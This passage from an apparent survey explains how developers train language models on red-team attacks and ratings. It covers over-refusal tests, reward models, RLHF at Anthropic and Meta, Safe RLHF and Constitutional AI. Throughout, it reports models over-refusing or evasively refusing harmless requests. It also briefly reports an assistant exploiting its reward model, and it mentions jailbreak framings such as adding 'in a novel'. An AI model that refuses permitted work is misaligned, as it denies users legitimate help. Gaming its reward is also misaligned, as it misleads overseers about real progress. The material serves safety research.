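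That result is weak evidence about triggers, since a model that refused everything would score the same. The results with *α* at 0.2 are better evidence, because the model refused 71% of the edited requests but only 45% of versions reworded so loosely that they lost several original details. Another model's internal activity was closer to its activity on the triggers when it refused a harmless request than when it answered one. Both results suggest that refusal generalizes from the attacks to requests that resemble them.

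### XSTest, an early test of over-refusal

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had seen the same problem in models they hadn't trained. Their test has 250 safe questions of ten kinds, including figures of speech, video games, history and the private details of fictional characters. It also has 200 unsafe questions, each made by changing a safe one as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, becomes one about killing a person.

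The largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6% when used with its original system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every conversation. It refused 24 of the 25 questions about an alarming act in a safe context, such as a game. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%, so training caused only part of the over-refusal. The model refused almost all of the unsafe questions with or without the prompt. Mistral 7B refused under 1% of the safe questions but complied with most of the unsafe ones.

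Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", in which models react to certain words rather than to the meaning of the whole question. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe prompts during Llama 2's safety training, but couldn't check because Meta hadn't published the data. Meta's tests are consistent with this explanation. Llama 2 refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, and wrongful refusals on 210 borderline prompts like this one rose from 15% to 27% as Meta added safety data.

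XSTest is better at revealing over-refusal than at ruling it out, because its questions are all short, in English and without earlier conversation. Researchers still use it, for example in *ARES* (2026), which tests a method for repairing models after automated red-teaming.

Röttger and colleagues consider over-refusal less serious than compliance with harmful requests. They suggest that a developer might reasonably refuse dangerous requests set in fiction, because otherwise adding "in a novel" becomes an easy jailbreak. This argument is fair when the only choices are to comply or refuse, but weaker when a model can write the clerk's scene without the message.

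### When most refusals are mistakes

Even a low rate of wrongful refusal matters because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it refuses 990 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so about 91% of its refusals are mistakes.

The share of mistakes depends mostly on the error rate for harmless requests:

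| Harmless requests refused | Mistaken refusals per million requests | Share of all refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9% |

A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts hides this, because the first model looks excellent on it, with 99 correct refusals for every mistaken one.

The same arithmetic applies to extra caution. If more training on attacks raised correct refusals from 99% to 99.9% and wrongful refusals from 1% to 2%, the model would refuse nine more harmful requests and 9,990 more harmless ones per million requests. That might be worthwhile if the nine were about biological weapons, but hardly if they were for insults. Developers therefore have good reason to accept different error rates for different subjects.

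### How many safety examples a model needs

Bianchi and colleagues tested how the amount of safety data affects both kinds of error. They took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-team data, had GPT-3.5 write safe answers, most of them refusals, and reviewed the answers by hand. They also had GPT-3.5 rephrase each question as an instruction, so "How do I break into a house?" would become "Write a guide to breaking into a house." They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary ones from the public Alpaca dataset and trained three small models on each mix.

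Without any safety examples, one of the models gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 examples, roughly 2% to 5% of the mix, were enough to reduce it substantially. Standard tests of general ability showed no clear loss. With 2,000 examples, however, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 safe questions from an early version of XSTest. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts of that kind.

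To measure harm, the researchers trained another model on the scores from 0 to 4 that Anthropic's red-teamers had given their own attacks. This model had a similar fault: it also rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful, because its training data contained only red-team conversations. After the researchers added 2,000 harmless examples, it learned to distinguish helpful answers from harmful ones.

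The form of the prompts mattered as well as their number. Models trained on the original questions obeyed harmful instructions more often than models trained on the reworded ones. A developer that collects only questions may therefore leave its model vulnerable to harmful requests phrased as orders.

The exact numbers probably don't apply to current models, which are far larger and go through much more training. The tests also used direct requests rather than jailbreaks, and Bianchi and colleagues expected that skilled attackers could still get unsafe answers from their models. The lasting result is that a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse obviously harmful requests, and adding more of the same kind makes it refuse harmless ones too.

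### Harmless prompts that resemble the attacks

The remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble the attacks in wording and form, and to pair them with helpful answers. For the clerk's record, a matching prompt might keep the crime novel and the two turns on the plot, but ask for the text message in which the con man cancels dinner with his daughter. The target answer is that message. When the model is trained on both conversations, it can't use "crime novel" or "text message" to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so it has to rely on what the message would do.

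Xue and colleagues tested this by using their edited attacks as harmless training examples. They compared 248 of them with about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, using the same attacks in both cases. These are the results for the modified Llama 3 model:

| Test | Before training | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
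| Everyday chat requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects refused (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful requests not refused (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples did far better on harmless requests with about a ninetieth of the data, though they left the model slightly less safe. The model still refused more than half of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects. When the researchers used more loosely related rewordings instead, the model became safer but less helpful. The share of harmful requests that got through fell from 8% to about 4%, while refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 55% or more.

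The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of generic examples. Bianchi and colleagues saw nothing like the refusal of nearly all school maths problems when they added up to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 from the same Alpaca data. Some other feature of the newer study's training, perhaps the weight on the attacks, must have contributed. Xue and colleagues also identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the exact rates are uncertain. However, matched examples kept their advantage with a second model family and with two other training methods.

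Writing matched prompts takes care, because an edit that leaves some of the harm in place trains the model to comply with a harmful request. Xue and colleagues checked that GPT-4o would answer their edited prompts, so the new model could inherit GPT-4o's mistakes. A developer could ask red-teamers to submit a harmless version with each successful attack, since they know which part made the attack succeed.

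### Which attacks to train on

A developer may have more attacks than it can use, because each one needs a good target answer and preferably a harmless partner. One way to choose a varied set is to pick attacks from many named categories, such as role play or disguised wording. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, question whether these categories reflect differences in how a model processes attacks. They collected 1,494 jailbreaks from 32 papers and recorded the internal activity that each produced in Mistral 7B just before it answered. Attacks from different categories often produced very similar activity.

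They therefore chose attacks that were far apart in this internal space. After reducing each attack's activity to 25 numbers, they repeatedly added the attack farthest from all those already chosen. They fine-tuned the model on 50 to 100 of these attacks and a fixed set of harmless instructions, then compared the result with random selection on two tests of 2,000 new attacks each.

Selection by internal activity led to more refusals than random selection in all twelve comparisons, but the differences were small. After training on 100 selected attacks, the model refused 498 of the 2,000 attacks on one test, compared with 461 after training on 100 random ones. On the other test, it refused 940, compared with 905. Adding attacks usually helped at least as much as choosing them well. For example, the model refused more on both tests after training on 100 random attacks than after training on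 90 selected ones. Kang and colleagues didn't compare their method with selection by category, so their results don't show that selecting by category works less well.

Their scores measure how often the model refuses attacks but not how often it refuses harmless requests, so part of the gain could come from the model refusing more of everything. A developer choosing what to add next may benefit more from a harmless prompt that resembles an attack already in the set than from another attack.

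## Training a reward model on ratings and using it in reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning needs a good target answer for every attack, which someone has to write or check. RLHF avoids most of that work. The developer trains a reward model on people's choices between responses, has the main model answer the attacks again, and reinforces the answers that score highly. The most detailed public accounts of doing this with red-team data date from 2022 and 2023.

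### From choices to scores

A rater who compares two responses doesn't give either of them a score, so the reward model has to infer scores from many such choices. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a strength of exp(*r*), where *r* is its score and exp(*r*) means the constant *e* raised to the power *r*. The probability that people prefer response A to response B is A's share of the total strength:

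*P*(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(*r*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*r*<sub>B</sub>))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*r*<sub>A</sub>) leaves a formula that depends only on the difference between the scores:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>))) = σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

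Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product of many thousands of numbers below 1, which is awkward to compute. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a loss to minimise. Each comparison then contributes:

loss = −ln σ(*r*<sub>preferred</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>)

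A red-teamer who picks the worse response supplies this label in reverse, so the clerk's choice, the ready-to-send message, has to go in the "rejected" place. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the safe response 0.4 and the harmful one 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the model gives the correct order a probability of only 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Training then raises the safe response's score and lowers the harmful one's. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.69 and the loss 0.37.

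A developer that forgot to reverse the label would train the model to reward fraud. Bai and colleagues mention a similar accident in an earlier project, where a reversed sign in the code led researchers to train GPT-2, an early language model, to write fluent text with as negative a tone as possible.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning, and a score by itself can't show whether a response is acceptable.

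### What a gap between scores means

Raters don't always agree. Suppose that 80% of them find A more harmful than B and 20% find the opposite. If the reward model puts B ahead by a gap of *g*, its average loss on this pair is:

−0.8 × ln σ(*g*) − 0.2 × ln σ(−*g*)

Widening the gap reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where σ(*g*) = 0.8, so *g* = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. More ratings with the same split would keep the gap near that value. With 95% agreement, the gap would settle near 2.94. With full agreement, there is no best value, and the gap keeps growing until training stops. Bai and colleagues and Touvron and colleagues trained their reward models for only one pass over the data, to avoid fitting it too closely.

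So the gap reflects how consistently people choose, and reflects severity only where severity makes them agree. Nearly everyone may find one insult ruder than another, which produces a large gap. The same people may split evenly over two poison recipes because they can't tell which one would work.

Developers can ask raters how strongly they prefer one response over another. Anthropic did so but used the answers only to discard the weakest preferences, and counted the rest equally. Meta's annotators chose among four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. For its helpfulness reward model, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference between the two responses' scores before computing the loss, so that clearer preferences required a wider gap. The largest margins it tried raised accuracy slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9%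 overall.

Reward models of this kind normally have an overall accuracy of 60–70%, since many pairs of responses are close in quality. Meta's safety reward model predicted the annotators' choice in 94.3% of pairs where they had marked one response as significantly better, and in 55.3% of pairs where they were least sure. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

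### Training against the score

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model in training writes a response *y* to a prompt *x*, and the reward model scores it. Training tries to maximise this quantity, averaged over many prompts and responses:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × (drift from the starting model)

The drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. It is the average, over responses the model writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become since the start of training. A response that has become 20 times more likely counts as ln 20, or about 3, in that average. The number *β* sets how heavily drift is penalized.

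The penalty is there because a reward model is most reliable on responses like those its raters saw, but training rewards anything that scores well, including odd text that people would dislike. Touvron and colleagues found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced this problem. They set *β* at 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Anthropic used 0.001. Since the divergence usually stayed below 100, the penalty rarely lowered a response's score by more than 0.1 points, and its researchers thought they might not need it.

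Anthropic made the prompts from the recorded attacks by deleting both responses from each comparison and keeping the conversation up to the user's last message. In the clerk's case, that leaves the two turns about the plot and her request for the con man's text message. The model writes a new response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. When the same prompt comes up again, the model may answer differently and get a different score. This method doesn't require people to write good answers, but the model must sometimes produce one itself, because the training can only reinforce responses that the model generates.

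The clerk's choice therefore affects this stage only through the reward model, which also learned from thousands of other choices. Prompts don't need ratings, so a developer can easily add more. Anthropic used 137,000 prompts from its comparisons and another 369,000 that a language model wrote after seeing about ten good human-written examples at a time. Training was about equally efficient on both kinds of prompts.

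Meta mostly used a simpler method. Its largest model generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the answer the reward model scored highest, as if a person had written it. Meta fine-tuned its smaller models on the same answers. At first, each version was trained only on answers from the version before it, and the third version got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding back the best answers from earlier versions. It added the reinforcement learning described above only for the last version.

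Anthropic also measured how far a model can exploit its reward model. The researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one and scored its responses with the other. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores, so some of the apparent progress wasn't real. Because the same crowdworkers supplied both halves, the two reward models could also share mistakes that this test would miss. When crowdworkers compared successive versions of the final assistant directly, they found less improvement than the scores predicted. Much of this gap arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the test prompts.

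### Anthropic's assistant of 2022

Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the red-team set, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers chose which workers to keep by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, and did not check whether the workers' choices agreed with anyone else's.

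The responses came from three generations of models:

| Model that wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Early assistant, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Same assistant, with a reward model picking the best of several responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

To see how the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness interact, the researchers trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of red-team data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at predicting which response red-teamers would find less harmful, and one trained only on red-team data did much worse than chance on helpfulness.

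These reward models did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time, so they had learned something that was wrong for the other task. The likely reason is that a more thorough response is usually better when the question is ordinary, but more harmful when the request is for help with a robbery. A reward model trained only on ordinary requests will therefore favour the robbery plan, and one trained only on attacks will favour evasive answers to everything.

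Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and red-team comparisons did well on both. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models may first classify the request and then apply the matching standard. Larger reward models did this better and depended less on the exact mixture. When the researchers gave each red-team comparison ten times the weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest reward model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% for the largest (52 billion). Current models are far larger, so the exact proportions probably matter less now than in 2022.

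Red-teamers found the assistant trained only for helpfulness far easier to attack. The assistant trained on both kinds of data was much less harmful and still very helpful, although crowdworkers preferred the helpfulness-only version when they judged helpfulness alone.

### What the weekly updates left out

As an assistant improves, its responses become better than any the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. To address this, for about five weeks Anthropic gave crowdworkers its best current assistants, added their new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new assistant on the larger set. It ran several versions of the assistant at once, because reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied and a single version would have produced repetitive data.

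To test whether the fresh data helped, the researchers trained two assistants on about 44,000 comparisons each. One was trained only on comparisons from the early assistant, and the other on equal parts from all three generations. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. The comparisons also got harder, as the final reward model's accuracy fell from 74% on the early responses to 67% on the newest.

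But the experiment tested only helpfulness, and the weekly updates added no red-team comparisons. Nearly all of the reward model's training data on harm came from attacks on the early assistant, yet the model was then used to score responses from much stronger ones. Fresh ratings probably help with red-teaming too, perhaps even more because attackers adapt, but this study doesn't test that.

### How picking the worse response taught evasion

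Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's assistants gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. When the researchers separated the scores by type of prompt, they found that one such assistant scored near the top of the range on red-team prompts but only in the ordinary range on helpfulness prompts. The researchers had trained it too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness.

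Bai and colleagues give two reasons. One is that evasion is easy to learn. A reply such as "I can't answer that" probably scores well on almost any attack, so the model only has to recognise the attack. Another of their experiments suggests that recognising attacks is easy. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of their largest model, using ordinary prompts and only ten harmful ones. Given one new prompt of each kind, the classifier scored the harmful one as more suspicious about 94% of the time.

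The other reason is that, during data collection, each conversation continued from the more harmful response. After the first turn, the data therefore contained almost no conversations in which the assistant had handled an attacker well. Without examples of very good responses at that point, the reward model could learn what to avoid but had little basis for preferring a thoughtful reply to a blank refusal. The researchers wanted the assistant to behave more like a "hostage negotiator", who explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it.

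Anthropic had red-teamers pick the more harmful response so that they could push the model as far as it would go, which was useful for studying harm. For training, the researchers recommend having people pick the better response instead. But in early trials, crowdworkers who had to provoke harm and then choose the least harmful response got confused and often made mistakes. A developer could avoid this confusion by letting the attacker steer the conversation and having someone else rate the responses afterwards, though this adds labour. Rating afterwards also doesn't change the earlier turns, so some conversations should continue from the better response as well.

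The diagnosis is plausible and fits with how few proper refusals Chehbouni and colleagues found among the preferred responses. But Anthropic didn't train a second assistant on data collected the other way, so nobody knows how much of the evasiveness came from the direction of choice. Its researchers instead used more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which they say partly solved the problem. However, the final assistant's performance on the red-team comparisons didn't seem to improve during training, and they suspect the extra helpfulness prompts were the reason.

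### Llama 2's two reward models

Anthropic used one reward model to balance safety against helpfulness, while Meta trained one for each goal and chose between their scores with a fixed rule. Touvron and colleagues report that Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. For the safety comparisons, annotators again wrote the adversarial prompts, but they picked the safest response under Meta's guidelines, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers had picked the least safe one.

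Meta also trained its safety reward model on all of Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons. Ratings that Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to produce therefore helped train a model that Meta released.

Annotators compared pairs of responses and also marked each response as safe or unsafe. In 18% of the safety comparisons, only the preferred response was safe. Both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. A comparison alone can't distinguish these cases, so Meta added a term to the loss that used the safety labels directly. This raised the share of unsafe responses that the reward model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%, with a cut-off of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

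In reinforcement learning, Meta combined the two scores as follows:

- If annotators had tagged the prompt as risky, or if the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

Two of Meta's examples show what this does. An answer explaining how Ponzi schemes work and how their organisers set them up scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. If the prompt has a tag, the reward is a poor 0.21. Without a tag, the answer just clears the cut-off and earns 0.98. A refusal to help a car dealer cheat customers scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness, so with a tag it does very well. (Meta then rescaled the rewards, which doesn't change their order.)

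A lot depends on the tags, because the cut-off meant to catch unsafe answers to untagged prompts caught only 55% of unsafe responses in Meta's test. It rarely caught safe responses by mistake, since 89% of the responses that scored below it were unsafe.

For a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't count, so the safety reward model alone determines whether a good partial answer beats a bare refusal. When both responses were safe, that model predicted the annotators' choice only 56.9% of the time, barely better than guessing, even though Meta had mixed in 10% helpfulness data because it improved accuracy on such pairs. Whether annotators pick the safest response or the most harmful one, their ratings give little information about which safe response is the most useful, so both methods may leave a model with much the same gap.

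Meta argues that separate reward models make each one's task easier. Its figures support this only weakly:

| Reward model | Accuracy on Meta's safety comparisons | Accuracy on Meta's helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 63.2% |

The helpfulness reward model was trained on some safety comparisons, so it was a mixed model, and it scored within two points of the safety reward model on safety. Both models did at least as well as chance on the other's task, whereas Anthropic's unmixed reward models had done worse than chance.

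### Adding safety data to Llama 2

Meta also tested the effect of adding more safety data. It trained six versions of the model, each on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. The paper presents this as a change to the RLHF data, but the training recipe it gives for these versions is the one for supervised fine-tuning.

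As Touvron and colleagues added more safety data, the average safety score on adversarial prompts rose a lot and the worst responses gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score on ordinary prompts stayed about the same, which they attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data. They used their own reward models as judges, so any blind spot in those models would also affect these results.

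An average can also hide damage to a small number of requests. In the comedy roast example, the helpfulness score fell from 0.66 with 10% of the safety data to 0.38 with all of it, because the model trained on all of it wouldn't write any jokes. To look for such cases, Meta trained a classifier to detect refusals and counted how often the model wrongly refused requests for safety reasons. With all the safety data, it did so for about 0.05% of the ordinary helpfulness prompts, but for 27% of the borderline prompts mentioned earlier, such as the request for a Christmas crack recipe.

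Most users would never notice a false refusal rate of 0.05%, but a pastry cook or crime novelist whose normal requests resemble the borderline set would be refused often. Extra helpfulness data kept false refusals rare for the average user but did not protect these users, who would benefit most from the matched harmless prompts described in the previous section.

### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

Meta's rule switches between two scores at a fixed point. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead maximises helpfulness within a safety limit that the model has to meet. Its raters supplied the same safe-or-unsafe labels and separate rankings as in BeaverTails.

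The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, *R*. The harmlessness rankings train a *cost model*, *C*, whose score is higher for more harmful responses. Here the more harmful response is the "winner", so a red-teamer's choice of the worse response would fit without being reversed. The loss for each pair has two parts:

loss = −ln σ(*C*<sub>more harmful</sub> − *C*<sub>less harmful</sub>) − (ln σ(*s*<sub>1</sub> × *C*<sub>1</sub>) + ln σ(*s*<sub>2</sub> × *C*<sub>2</sub>))

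The first part is the usual pairwise loss. In the second, *s* is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe, so training pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, which it does not do in an ordinary reward model. If both of the clerk's responses had contained the fraudulent message, the first part would still train the model to rank them, but the second would push both costs above zero.

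The goal is then to maximise the average of *R* while keeping the average of *C* at or below a chosen limit. A standard way to do this is to maximise *R* − *λC*, where the multiplier *λ* sets how heavily harm counts, and to adjust *λ* during training. It is raised when the recent average of *C* is over the limit and lowered when it is under.

An invented example shows why the price matters. Suppose that three answers to the clerk's request have these rewards and costs:

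| Answer | *R* | *C* | *R* − *λC* at *λ* = 0.1 | at *λ* = 0.5 | at *λ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fraudulent message | 2.0 | 3 | **1.7** | 0.5 | −4.0 |
| Scene without the message | 1.5 | −1 | 1.6 | **2.0** | 3.5 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | −2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | **4.0** |

If the penalty for harm is small, the fraudulent message scores highest. If the penalty is very large, the refusal scores highest, because its extra margin of safety outweighs the scene's other advantages. The scene scores highest only when the penalty is somewhere in between. A developer using a fixed penalty has to guess the right size in advance, and that size may change as the model improves. With an adjustable penalty, a model that already meets the limit on harm gets less reward for becoming even more cautious.

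However, the limit applies to the average cost across responses. Nine refusals with a cost of −2 and one dangerous answer with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which meets a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every response but found that hard to do with reinforcement learning. They made the average limit stricter in the second and third rounds, lowering it from 0 to −3.

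### Results over three rounds

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small model with little safety training, and repeated the process three times. Many of the first round's prompts came from the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had published. The model learned to handle most of these, so from the second round the researchers attacked each new version and added the kinds of prompts that worked. Because members of the research team did this red-teaming, the study supports using fresh attacks in general but isn't evidence for using external red-teamers.

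Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the model after the third round. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points above Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons, respectively. GPT-4's evaluations also showed large gains in both.

Some of this improvement was easy to get because Alpaca was weak to begin with, so comparisons with other methods are better evidence about the algorithm itself. In one, the researchers had people give a single overall preference between first-round responses and trained a model on those preferences. The model became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Raters also agreed less often on the overall preference (61.65%) than on helpfulness (69.00%) or safety (66.53%)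 separately.

The researchers then tried seven fixed penalty weights for harm, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest weights improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable weight, according to GPT-4's evaluation. This is reasonable evidence that adjusting the weight helps, at least for one small model that answered single messages. The experiment didn't test long conversations like the clerk's, and Dai and colleagues list conversations as future work.

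### Competing rewards for reasoning and answers

All of these methods score only the final response. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that this often doesn't help them tell a novelist from a fraudster. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and used an automatic classifier to check both the reasoning and the answers. In most cases the reasoning never considered anything harmful. When it did, the answer tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar conclude that the reasoning often works as a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has in effect already made.

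The goal was a model that would think through what a harmful reading of the request involves and still give a safe answer. So on harmful prompts, one reward was higher for more harmful reasoning, up to a cap, and another was higher for a safer answer. On harmless prompts, the only reward was for helpfulness.

Adding the two rewards and applying the total to the whole text failed. Answers quickly became about as safe as they could get, and after that only more harmful reasoning could raise the total. That reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful. The researchers then trained only on responses whose answers still had room to improve, but this made the reasoning less harmful, when they wanted it to be more harmful. They succeeded by applying each reward only to the part of the text it was meant for. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the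 training compared the reasoning in each response with the reasoning in the other seven, and each answer with the other seven answers.

The researchers tested the resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, on automated jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that look harmful, including those from XSTest. They combined its rates of resisting attacks and of answering harmless prompts into a score from 0 to 1:

| Training | Combined score |
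|---|---|
| Reward for a safe answer only | 0.892 |
| Both rewards, applied to the whole text | 0.910 |
| Each reward applied to its own part (SEAR-1.5B) | 0.930 |

SEAR-1.5B also beat the 0.909 scored by a model nearly five times its size that had earlier safety training. The gains are modest, and the combined score is lenient, since a model that refused everything would still get 0.71. In another test, the researchers replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text from a model without safeguards. On one set of prompts, SEAR's answers scored 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for the model trained only for safe answers. On another set, the scores were 0.815 and 0.769.

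One drawback of the method is that the model deliberately writes out harmful material in its reasoning. A developer would have to hide or filter the reasoning, because users who can read it would see that material even if the final answer is safe. Kim and Kumar also suggest that other kinds of exploration might reduce over-refusal better than pursuing the most harmful reading.

The safety rewards came from the automatic classifier, with no human ratings. To use red-teamers' ratings in such a scheme, a developer would have to show the red-teamers the reasoning and ask them to rate it separately from the answer, because a single score for the whole text would bring back the problem the researchers had to solve.

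## Using models to extend or replace human attacks and ratings

Kim and Kumar's safety rewards came from a classifier instead of human raters. Models can also write the attacks in place of red-teamers. A developer can make either substitution or both. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaced human ratings of harm and added many generated attacks to the human-written ones. Meta's MART (2023) expanded a small set of human prompts into many new attacks, but still used reward models trained on human ratings to judge the results.

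### Constitutional AI: judging by written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and 42,496 prompts that people had written to attack Anthropic's earlier models. A language model given a few examples wrote another 140,335 prompts, for a total of 182,831.

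The first stage produces target answers for supervised fine-tuning:

1. The helpful assistant answers an adversarial prompt, often harmfully.
2. The researchers draw one of 16 written principles at random and have the model criticise its own answer under it.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove what it criticised.
4. The model repeats the last two steps with newly drawn principles until it has written four revisions.
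5. The researchers fine-tune a base model on all the revisions, mixed with the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary prompts.

The assistant would probably respond to the clerk's request by writing the con man's message. It might then point out in its critique that a real fraudster could send the same text, and revise its response to keep the scene but drop the message. This process still uses the clerk's prompt, but it doesn't require her to choose between two responses.

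The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and with large models, revisions made without a critique were about as harmless. The researchers kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

In the second stage, a model's ratings replace human ones. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each adversarial prompt. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, a randomly drawn principle and the two responses, labelled A and B. The researchers record the probability it gives to each letter. If it gives 0.60 to A and 0.15 to B, A's share of the combined probability is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. In the reward model's loss, this share has the same effect as human raters splitting 80% to 20%, and it moves the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses towards ln 4, or about 1.39.

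These graded labels worked much better than treating every choice as certain. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the assistant trained on them gave more extreme responses. The researchers then limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so even a confident judgement could pull the gap only towards ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

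Anthropic mixed the 182,831 comparisons made this way with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both and used it in reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage added another 491,142 generated adversarial prompts, so people had written only about 6% of the attacks in it. People still supplied all the helpfulness ratings and the principles, and they tested the results with 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness alone.

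Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on red-teamers' ratings, at a given level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing human raters with a model. The human ratings came from the earlier campaign, in which workers picked the more harmful response, and Bai and colleagues suspect those ratings rewarded evasion. In the new tests, they told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two harmless responses. Better instructions to the human raters might have closed some of the gap.

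Too much training with this method made the assistant overly harsh or led it to add the same reassurance to most replies, telling users that they were valued and cared for. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help and required no new ratings. They had chosen the principles ad hoc for research and thought a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them.

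### From principles to graders

OpenAI broke such principles down into smaller questions in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The paper first describes a problem with human ratings of responses to requests about self-harm. Some raters had favoured responses that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which wouldn't help someone in another country. A developer may have to collect the ratings again to correct such a mistake.

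Under their method, the content rules first determine whether the model should comply with a prompt, refuse plainly or refuse more sympathetically. A grading model then estimates the probability that each of several simple statements about the response is true, for example that it contains an apology or that it judges the user. A formula with fitted weights combines these probabilities into a score, which OpenAI adds to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness.

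People still had to write the rules, supply the helpfulness comparisons and label about 500 responses. OpenAI used those labeled responses to tune the grader's instructions. The resulting model scored 97.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and over-refusal, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety ratings.

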